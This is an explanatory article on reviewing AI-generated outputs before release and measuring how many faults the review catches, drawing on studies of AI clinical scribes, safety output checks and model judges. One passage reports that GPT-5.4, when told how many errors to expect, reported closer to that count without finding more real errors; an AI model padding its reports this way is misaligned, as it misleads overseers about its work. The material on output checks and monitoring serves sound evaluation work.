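# Reviewing AI-generated outputs before release, and measuring whether the review works

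## What a review stage does, and why fluent text can hide faults

Output review means checking the text, code and other material that AI models generate before anyone uses it. The checker can be a fixed rule, a classifier, a second language model or a person. A review stage is any step at which a checker examines an output and determines what happens to it. Release is the moment the output reaches its user, its reader, a patient record or a production system.

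Research on clinical notes gives an idea of how many faults a review may face. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft consultation notes for the clinician to sign. They found at least one verified failure in 177 of the 565 resulting notes (31.3%). Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. There were 42 findings of this sort, from ten consultations, but the same error could turn up in more than one search, and there were about 13 distinct errors.

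None of the testing took place in a live clinic. In 57 of the consultations, UK doctors talked to actors. Another 45 were US outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. The scribes had no patient records, which probably inflated the number of invented identities and dates. Without those errors, the rate is 24.8%.

A language model made twelve passes over every note and proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 cleared a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate, a third decided the cases where they disagreed, and 618 findings remained. A physician co-author, working blind, upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The two clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed into their samples to be genuine errors, so this strict count is probably too low.

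How much too low it is depends on what counts as a fault. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found failures in 27.8%. Fox and colleagues then gave one of the same models the same evidence with a less strict instruction, to keep any point that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. With that instruction, the model found faults in 96.5% of the notes. The less strict instruction is closer to what the person responsible for an output would call a defect, which is anything they would send back if they knew of it.

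### Kinds of defect

A false statement in the output is an error of commission. One AI scribe's note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for cramps. Another scribe recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A reviewer who has the recording can settle such cases by checking the note against it.

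An omission is necessary information that the output leaves out. In one case, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. The reviewer has no sentence to check and must first know what should be there. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of finding omissions to this lack of text in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Omissions are also harder to prove. The strict panel in the census upheld 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements, but only 6.1% of those about missing facts. This may partly explain why omissions make up only 23.1% of the census findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers.

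Some faults fall between the two. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately retracted the suggestion and chose a different brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied, which was false even though the clinician had mentioned it.

Forbidden content is a different kind of defect because it can be accurate. Instructions for making a weapon break a content policy whether or not they are correct, so the reviewer needs to check them against the policy rather than a source.

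Code can run and still do the wrong thing. For example, a payment function that charges the customer again whenever the page reloads will produce no error message. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes syntactically correct code that violates the design intent, and rates such faults as harder to detect than syntax errors. To find one, a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do.

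### Flagged and passed outputs

Suppose that a review examines 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a defect, and that it flags 125.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The defect rate is the share of outputs that contain a defect before review, here 10%. The catch rate, also called recall or detection rate, is the share of defective outputs that the review flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound outputs that the review wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are defective, 80 of 125, or 64%. The 20 defective outputs that the review missed become escaped defects on release.

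Precision depends on the defect rate as well as on the reviewer. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were defective, a reviewer with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would raise 16 true flags and 49 false ones, and precision would drop to about 25%.

In these terms, the 31.3% in the census is a defect rate under one strict standard. Fox and colleagues looked at the notes as the scribes produced them and did not measure how many of the failures a signing clinician would have caught.

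A review stage judges a model's outputs one at a time after launch. Testing before launch gives the model's average result on a set of tasks, which helps a developer decide whether to launch it but is little help in judging a single output. The scribes in the census averaged 1.09 verified findings per note, yet the median note had none and the worst had 18.

### From prompt to release

An output begins with a request. The system around the model may refuse the request or look up documents to go with it. Unless it refuses, the model generates a draft a piece at a time, and the finished draft goes to a reader or triggers an action.

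A check that runs during generation can stop a forbidden answer after the first sentence. But it can't take into account text that hasn't been generated yet, and if the system displays words as they appear, the user has already read everything before the stop. A check on the finished draft can compare the whole output with its sources, but the user has to wait for it. The last chance to check comes just before a step that is hard to undo, such as putting code into production, sending a payment or signing a note into the record. For notes written by AI scribes, the clinician's signature serves as this last check.

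Wherever the check takes place, it can lead to one of four decisions: release the output unchanged, have the model or an editor revise it, block it, or escalate it. A revised version may need checking too. Escalation means passing the output from a cheap check to a more expensive one, often review by a person. Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine has produced and overlook signs that it is wrong.

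Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe a designed review stage in some detail. SAFESHIELD is a safety system for small language models that organisations run on their own machines. Before generation it screens the request, classifies the user's intent and, where the answer needs outside grounding, retrieves passages from a document collection. After generation a stage named Output Check examines every response in four ways:

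- The response filter screens the text again for harmful or disallowed material.
- The semantic check looks for harmful content that lies in the meaning of the response and that explicit filter rules may miss.
- The consistency check has the model answer several more times under different random settings and compares the answers. Low agreement suggests that the model is guessing.
- Faithfulness validation asks the small model whether the retrieved passages support the response. It runs only when there are passages to compare.

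Output Check then either releases the response or blocks it and sends a safe alternative. It has no option to revise or escalate. The system logs every decision, including releases, with the rule or threshold behind it and the evidence consulted, so that someone can later find out why a bad response was released.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Output Check worked as a second line of defence against harmful requests. Together, the input and output checks stopped 88.0% of 200 harmful prompts and 10.5% of 200 benign ones. On another set of 400 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 0.25% of the time with or without Output Check, because the input check had already stopped most of them. With the input check off, Output Check reduced the success rate from 16.5% to 6.75%.

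The review stage relied heavily on retrieved passages to check factual support. In 200 cases with such passages, it made the right decision 96.0% of the time. When the researchers withheld the passages from the release decision and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 69.5% and the share of responses blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%.

The consistency check needs no outside evidence, so it is weaker and misses any false answer that the model repeats every time. Zhou and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The check reached 72% on 400 responses, 64 of which were false.

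### Fluency as evidence

Having a careful reader look over the draft is not enough, partly because the usual signs of careless work are missing. The notes with invented examinations had the layout and vocabulary of competent notes.

The theory behind this is fairly solid. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows why this training produces correct grammar but also factual errors. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it in training can only produce a plausible date.

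Their proof turns the model into a judge of its own possible outputs. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and try this classifier on an even mixture of valid texts and random errors. The share of errors in what the model generates then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

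where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text, and is normally small after this phase of training. For each birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is small as well. With no information about the date, the classifier does hardly better than a coin, its misclassification rate approaches one half, and the lower bound on errors approaches one. For spelling the classifier is nearly always right and the bound forces almost no errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

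The proof concerns the first phase of training. Later phases can reduce false statements, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work against this by giving no credit for "I don't know". For an example in their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, in day-month form and only if known. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were in the requested format, but none fell in the right season.

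A reviewer can use the model's own probabilities to tell true sentences from false ones only to a limited extent. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods of detecting false outputs from four openly available models. One method was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that produced it. Its AUROC was 67% to 76% on question answering and 54% to 64% on summaries, the latter not far above chance. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it gets wrong, so poor measurement is not the only problem.

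Readers can't see a text's perplexity and have only the prose to go by. They used to have some reason to trust good prose. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal closely tailored to the job was a sign of effort, which predicted that the worker would complete the job. One standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. After language models became widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that, on the same platform, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced, while employers turned to work histories instead.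 Both studies measure tailoring, which is not quite fluency, but they suggest that readers with money at stake can learn to discount a cue that has become easy to produce.

There is less evidence on how readers judge false text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries described invented subjects, such as a fictional Chinese dynasty or a made-up molecule, and the researchers matched these to the true ones in length and tone. Without any label or source, readers gave the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". When a panel beside the text correctly showed how many claims had support, the averages were 3.93 for the fabricated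 summaries and 8.08 for the true ones.

So these readers could not pick out polished fabrications unaided. We can't tell from the experiment whether the polish was to blame, because there were no clumsy versions for comparison. The unlabeled true and false texts also covered different topics, and the participants were not experts in those topics.

Other results are mixed. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found scientific texts more credible after AI models had passed them along, whether the original was hedged or assertive. But the models had also made hedged wording more assertive, so better style was not the only change. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) reports that readers of news about South Africa did not automatically take more readable text to be truer.

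It is still a conjecture that fluent text hides faults from people whose job is to review. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls it a plausible concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Fox and colleagues expect invented details in clinical notes to be easy to miss, but say that this is an inference. A direct test would put the same error into a fluent and a clumsy version of the same output and compare how often reviewers find it.

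## Measuring how many faults a review catches

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing how many errors there were. A review stage records what it flagged but not what it missed, so that information has to come from another source, such as errors that a researcher planted, a slower and more careful check, or a second reviewer.

### Coverage and the escape rate

The coverage of a review can mean either the share of outputs it checks or the share of defect types that at least one of its checks can detect. A spelling checker that runs on every article has 100% coverage in the first sense, but it can't detect an invented source. A figure of "100% coverage" is therefore of little use to readers unless they know which share it refers to.

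Four things have to happen before a review removes a defect. A checker has to review the output and detect the defect, someone has to act on the flag, and the repair has to be correct. Call the defect rate q, the share of outputs that go to review c, and the catch rate among reviewed outputs r. If the reviewed outputs are a random selection, the review detects defects in a share qcr of all outputs. If every flag also leads to a sound repair, the share of outputs that still contain a defect on release is

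escape rate = q(1 − cr)

With a defect rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, reviewing every output reduces the escape rate to 0.1%. Reviewing a random half reduces it only to 0.55%, and even a perfect reviewer reading that half would leave it at 0.5%. These figures assume that every defect caught is repaired correctly. If people act on only 90% of the flags and get 90% of the repairs right, full review removes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the defects, and the escape rate is 0.27%.

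Most organisations would rather review the outputs that look suspicious than a random selection. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an identity for this case. Let b be the share of outputs selected for review and R the share of all defective outputs that end up in the selection. The defect rate among the outputs that nobody reviews is then

q(1 − R)/(1 − b)

A random 5% of outputs contains about 5% of the defects, so the defect rate among the rest stays at 1%. If a suspicion score places half of the defects in the selected 5%, the rate among the rest falls to 0.53%. R measures only selection, and the reviewer still has to find the defects in the selected outputs.

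Gulati and Wunder compared two such scores on mathematics problems answered by three small open models. One score was the model's own probability of answering "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. The other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With 5% of answers selected, the probe's selection contained between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. In one of the six comparisons, the two scores did not differ clearly in AUROC, yet the probe's selection contained 9.3 points more of the errors. This is because AUROC reflects the average of R over every possible review budget, from 0% to 100% of answers, while a team that can read only one answer in twenty is affected only by R at 5%.

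### Rare defects

Suppose a reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate examines 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are defective.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

This reviewer is good by most standards, but only 15% of its flags are right. Although it catches nearly all of the defects and wrongly flags only a small share of sound outputs, sound outputs are so much more common that the wrong flags outnumber the right ones.

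A team that looks only at the flagged outputs can work out this precision but not the catch rate. The same 585 flags, with the same 90 defects among them, could have come from a stream with 900 defects, of which the review missed 810. People who check flags may also tend to agree with them. In the census of AI-written clinical notes by Fox and colleagues, the two clinicians upheld almost every item they were shown, including those the model panel had rejected. The researchers point out that they can't tell from this whether the flags are nearly always right or the clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check.

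To learn the catch rate, the team has to check the outputs that passed. Suppose the true catch rate is 90% and 10 of the 9,415 outputs that passed are defective. An auditor who read 500 of them, chosen at random, and recognised every defect would find about half a defect on average. About 58% of such audits would find no defects, which would suggest a catch rate of 100%. If the auditor found one defect, the team would estimate that about 19 had escaped in all and that the catch rate was 83%. If the auditor found two, the estimated catch rate would be 70%. To find five escaped defects on average, the auditor would have to read about 4,700 outputs.

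An audit that finds nothing does at least give an upper limit. If a share q of outputs were defective, the chance of drawing k sound ones in a row would be (1 − q)^k. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the audit at 95% confidence:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

This approximation is called the rule of three. Finding no failures in 300 audits puts the upper bound on the defect rate at about 1%. In the example, finding none in 500 audits puts the upper bound for passed outputs at 0.6%, so as many as 56 defects may have escaped and the catch rate may be as low as 62%.

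*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies the rule to short financial briefs drafted by a small Claude model. A deterministic program checked 140 briefs against company filings and found no natural errors, so the error rate should be below 2.1%. Lijo calls the count of 140 generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and were not really independent. With a clean audit of 20, the upper limit would be 14%. The rule also assumes that the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor recognises only 80% of defects, the upper limit after 300 clean audits is about 1.2%.

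### Planted errors

Planting errors avoids the problem of rarity. A researcher inserts known defects into outputs thought to be sound, sends the outputs through the review and counts how many defects the reviewer finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests models on scientific manuscripts, and its edits can be very small. One changed a 2.25× speed-up in the abstract to 2.5× and left the correct figure in the results. Another reversed a statement that the training and test data did not overlap. The rest of the manuscript still contradicts the altered passage, so a careful reader has a fair chance of noticing the error.

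The share of faults a review catches depends heavily on which errors the test uses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used a list of 62 error types to put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Litvak then made the errors subtler, in part by deleting important text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. The same reviewers would have scored much better on the first set than on the last. Litvak also spread the errors evenly over the categories, while the mix in real papers is unknown.

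Planted errors give a catch rate but not necessarily a false-alarm rate. The original psychology papers had faults of their own, so a comment that matched none of the planted errors could still be correct, and Litvak did not try to count false alarms. Counting them requires either outputs that someone has verified as sound or an expert who checks each comment.

The evaluation should also match each reported fault to a particular planted one. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compares a score based on the number of errors a model reports with a stricter score based on which errors it describes. When the prompt gave GPT-5.4 the expected number, its count score rose from 0.582 to 0.988, while its stricter score went from 0.201 to 0.202. The model reported closer to the expected number of errors without getting better at finding them. One Claude model's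 stricter score did rise, from 0.277 to 0.509, so the effect varies. The paper recommends not telling the reviewer how many errors to expect.

Omissions are harder to plant than false statements because documents often repeat facts. For their companion paper on omissions, Fox and colleagues mapped where clinical notes stated each of 1,791 facts and found that 32% appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often leaves the fact elsewhere in the note. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

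The main objection to the method is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Fox and colleagues measured how often one model reviewer gave a faulty text a lower score than its corrected version. It did so about 94% of the time for errors they had constructed, but only 83% of the time for errors in a separate collection curated by physicians. The gap can't all be attributed to planting, because the physicians' texts came without a transcript and the reviewer had less to check them against. Still, critics of planted errors would expect a gap in this direction. An inserted error can also leave traces that a natural error would not. In Lijo's experiment, a figure copied from another company appeared twice in the same brief, and the reviewer caught this kind of error most often.

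Tests with planted errors also usually contain a much higher share of defective outputs than real work does. Lijo mentions the low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A catch rate measured with errors in half the documents may therefore overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches when only one document in a hundred has one.

### Blind audits of natural outputs

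In a blind audit, an independent person or program checks a random sample of unaltered outputs, including ones that passed, without knowing what the review decided. Auditors who can see the review's flags may look harder at the flagged outputs and skim the others, and so repeat the review's mistakes. This method measures real errors in the proportions in which they occur, but it takes a lot of checking when defects are rare.

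The measured defect rate also depends on the auditor's standard, as Fox and colleagues found when they switched from the strict to the lenient instruction in the census. When they kept the strict instruction but used a model from another developer as the auditor, it found failures in 54.8% of the sampled notes, compared with 27.8% for the original auditor. Two organisations could therefore publish very different defect rates for the same outputs without either making a mistake. The standard also affects the catch rate, because it determines which missed items count as defects.

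A more thorough auditor helps only up to a point, because under either instruction the census could count only errors that at least one of its twelve searches had proposed.

### Comparison with an unreviewed arm

Another approach is to assign outputs at random to two groups, send only one group through review, and have the same blind auditor check both. In the running example, the audit should find defects in 1% of the unreviewed outputs and 0.1% of the reviewed ones. That is a 90% reduction, so the effective catch rate is 90%.

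This comparison measures the whole process from detection to repair, so the reviewed arm looks worse if reviewers ignore their own flags or introduce new errors while correcting old ones. Lijo recommends the same design for comparing AI-assisted with unaided work, and calls the difference in defect rates between the arms "excess escaped defects". An auditor who misses the same share of defects in both arms will understate the difference but can't create a false one. If the arms contain different kinds of defects, however, an auditor who is better at finding one kind than another can make the arms appear to differ when they don't.

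A baseline also helps interpret a high defect rate. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI-drafted notes. By the same rating, 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same encounters also contained hallucinations.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed outputs in an experiment takes a lot of auditing and can be risky. By the usual sample-size formula, a team would have to audit roughly 1,000 outputs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between fault rates of 1% and 0.1%. Releasing unreviewed medical notes or payment instructions for an experiment may be irresponsible, in which case the team can hold back both arms until the audit is complete.

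An experiment can also compare the same reviewer under different instructions, rather than review with no review. Lijo gave an AI reviewer the same 40 drafts with different descriptions of the drafter. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained an error, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate of 30%. A reviewer's catch rate can therefore change with its instructions.

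### Pairs and single outputs

Studies of model reviewers often use paired scoring. The reviewer scores two versions of the same output, one with a planted error and one without, and succeeds if it gives the faulty version the lower score. A reviewer that guessed would succeed half the time. In production, the reviewer sees only one version and has to decide whether to flag it.

The two measures can give very different impressions. In the omission study by Fox and colleagues, the best of eight basic reviewer designs ranked the note with the missing fact below the complete version 63.4% of the time, clearly better than chance. On single notes, with a threshold set in advance, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to run a review stage on. A likely explanation is that scores vary from note to note for many reasons, which hides the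 small effect of one missing fact. Comparing two versions of the same note removes that variation.

With single-output scoring, a threshold set on one collection of material may not suit another. Fox and colleagues took a more elaborate reviewer that had raised false alarms on 2.7% of the constructed clean notes and ran it on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. It flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the census had found no failure, and it caught 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, compared with 24.6% in the constructed set. Real notes leave out more facts throughout, so the reviewer flagged more notes of both kinds. The 22.4% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of the supposedly clean notes probably had omissions that the strict census did not count. Even so, a team that adopted the published threshold would have had several times as many flags as it expected.

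Precision carries over to new material even less well. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic check on model-drafted replies for an e-mail and request system. On 29 labelled drafts, the check had a precision of 0.733, a catch rate of 0.688 and a false-alarm rate of 0.308. These figures correspond to 11 of 16 bad drafts caught and 4 of 13 good ones blocked. The precision is this high only because more than half of the test drafts were bad. If 1% of drafts were bad, as in the running example, the same check would have a precision of about 2%.

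The test is also so small that the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 86% for the catch rate and from 13% to 58% for the false-alarm rate. Grynets and colleagues argue against combining such results into one score, because letting a bad draft through and blocking a good one are opposite failures, and a single score doesn't show which is more common.

### Two reviewers and the faults that neither found

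If two people review the same material independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. For example, if the first reviewer finds 30 faults and the second finds 24, with 18 in common, the second found 60% of the first reviewer's faults. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, the total is about 40. Together the two reviewers found 36 different faults, so about four remain.

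The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces it to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975, and proves that it works for two idealised proofreaders who work independently and whose individual chance of finding an error is the same for every error. With catch rates of 75% and 60%, as in this example, the proof guarantees an estimate within 50% of the true number, 95% of the time, only for texts with more than 2,000 errors. The formula may well be more accurate in practice than the proof guarantees.

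Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count animals. A common variant by Chapman adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 39.8 here. Software engineers have long used capture–recapture to estimate the defects left after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The paper notes that researchers in an early application used it on 13 review sessions of software requirements and designs, but could not check the estimate because they did not know the true number of defects.

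The assumption of independence is seldom true. Some faults are easier for everyone to find than others, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the material had ten more faults that neither reviewer could detect. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 40, although the true number was 50. AI reviewers do share such blind spots. Seven of Litvak's planted errors, all of them omissions, were missed by every system in the test. Shared blind spots are more likely when the reviewers are two copies of one model or two models with similar training.

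False alarms make the estimate too high. In ecology, a mistake in a genetic test can create a "ghost", a nonexistent animal that adds to the count but can never be caught again, so it doesn't add to the overlap. If each of the two reviewers also reported five faults that were not real, with none in common, the formula would give 35 × 29 / 18, or about 56. Someone should therefore confirm the findings before doing the calculation. Even then, the result is best treated as a minimum.

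### Faulty answer keys

All these methods compare the review with a reference that may itself be wrong. For example, evaluators often compare AI-written clinical notes with notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these clinician-written notes, from the public collections PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change the patient's care or understanding. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

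Missing facts made up 56% of the 1,030 discrepancies of all sizes in PriMock57. Others were plain errors or stated a guess as a certainty. For example, a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note gave a definite diagnosis.

The figure of 98 out of 98 sounds worse than it is. A single model did the audit under a strict standard, and the PriMock57 notes were meant to be short summaries, so many of the missing facts may be details the clinician chose to leave out. But the notes still have enough discrepancies to cause problems for anyone who uses them as an answer key. If a reference note omits an allergy, a reviewer that correctly reports the same omission in a scribe's note would be marked as raising a false alarm, and a scribe that recorded the allergy could lose marks for adding it.

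Fox and colleagues built a new answer key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each consultation, three further model checks looked for mistakes in the list, and the researchers used the checked list to repair the reference notes. On 27 consultations the researchers had written, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had put in. On the public collections, 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

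Agreement on which errors matter was also poor at first. Two models that graded the importance of the same details had a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other models, using written criteria on a larger set of items, reached 0.662. Because the models and items also changed, the written criteria may not account for all of the improvement. A team that wants to report the catch rate for serious defects should still define "serious" in writing before grading starts.

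### Correction for an imperfect judge

Human audits are slow, so many teams have a model audit a large number of outputs and then correct the result for the model's known mistakes. The model flags defective outputs at its catch rate r and sound ones at its false-alarm rate f. If the defect rate is q, the share of outputs that it flags is

p = rq + f(1 − q)

Solving for the defect rate gives

q = (p − f)/(r − f)

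This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation in terms of correct and incorrect answers. In the running example, the reviewer flags 5.85% of the outputs, so the formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 1%.

The correction works this well only because the example assumes that r and f are known. In practice, reviewers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the model have labelled. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate how the uncertainty in this sample affects the result. They consider a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. If this judge accepts 30% of the answers,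 getting a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples.

An error of ten points may be acceptable when comparing two models on a benchmark, but it is too large when estimating a defect rate of 1%. If a small calibration set put the false-alarm rate in the running example at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected defect rate would more than double, to 2.2%. An estimate of 6% would make it negative. To estimate the defect rate to within half a percentage point, the team would need people to label about 10,000 sound outputs, as many as the whole batch. The correction is therefore most useful where defects are common.

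A small calibration set may have to support corrections to a much larger set of judgements, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and calibrated it on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They used these error rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. The estimated false-alarm rate is based on only three mistakes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this uncertainty in their intervals, but had to assume that the error rates were the same throughout the larger set.

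Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator r − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and defective outputs equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any calibration error. J can also differ between the models under review. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

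Lee and colleagues show that the correction can remain valid when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, provided that the judge's decisions depend only on whether an answer is correct. In Fiedler's case study, the decisions clearly also depended on which model wrote the answer. Using one calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A team that changes its generating model should therefore label a new sample before relying on the old correction.

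### What a report of a review stage should state

Readers of a report need enough detail to reconstruct the table of flagged and passed outputs and to judge how far to trust it. A sound report should state:

- what counted as a defect, with the exact instructions and model version if a model did the audit;
- what share of outputs went to review, how the team selected them, and which kinds of defect no check could detect;
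- where the defects came from, and who verified the answer key;
- how many flagged and passed outputs the auditor checked, whether the audit was blind, and how many defects it found in each group;
- the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in actual use, together with the defect rate, since precision depends on all three;
- how many flags led to a change, and how many of the changes were correct;
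- when the team last calibrated the reviewer, and whether the generating model, the instructions or the type of work has changed since then.

Each rate should have an interval that allows for related outputs, because notes from the same consultation tend to share errors, as do decisions by the same reviewer. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, 95% intervals that treated the tasks as independent contained the true value only 88% of the time. Lijo also recommends deciding on the analysis and any subgroups in advance.

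For the running example, the team might report that the review flagged 585 of 10,000 outputs, that 90 of those flags were correct, and that a blind audit of 500 passed outputs found no defects. Together, these results show with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 62%. This bound is well below the true rate of 90%, but the team could not justify a higher one without a larger audit.

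## Checks by rule, by lookup and by running the code

A program can check some properties of an output without relying on a model's judgement, by comparing the output with an external reference such as a format specification, a results table, a library catalogue or the behaviour of older code. These checks use few resources and anyone can repeat them, but each answers only a narrow question.

| Check | What it compares | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
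|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The output's structure with a written specification | Every required field is present and has the right type | Whether the values are true |
| Figure matching | Numbers in the text with the source tables, and totals with their parts | The text and the tables agree | Whether the tables are right |
| Citation lookup | A reference with library catalogues | A matching work exists | Whether the work supports the claim |
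| Compilation | Code with the rules of the programming language | The code is well formed | What the code does when it runs |
| Testing | A program's results with the expected ones | The results are as expected on the chosen inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |

### Format and schema

Programs often exchange data in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A schema specifies which fields an answer must have, their types and sometimes their allowed values. A validator first tries to parse the answer and then compares it with the schema.

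Some providers enforce the schema during generation. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the developer supplies a schema and the model can't omit a required field or invent a value outside a permitted list. The two exceptions OpenAI mentions are refusals for safety reasons and answers cut off by the length limit.

A wrong value of the right type still passes a schema check. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that listed someone's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer", although the source text did not support the word "American". They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answers with a verified one. GPT-5.4's answers satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were correct, and 46.9% of the answers were correct in every field.

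The best model got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The strict scoring marked "United States" wrong where the verified answer was "American", and marked correct items wrong if they were in the wrong order. Some of these errors would therefore do no harm in practice, but a schema validator can't distinguish them from the others.

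### Figures within a document

A working system usually lacks the verified answers that Singh and colleagues had for comparison, but it may have the data and calculations behind a document's figures. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a system that uses these to check AI-drafted reports of clinical studies. The system has a series of gates, checks that halt the process if they fail. One gate compares figures in the text with the analysis output and the source data. Another checks that patient numbers add up. For example, if a study enrolled 1,000 patients and excluded 150, the analysis should cover 850.

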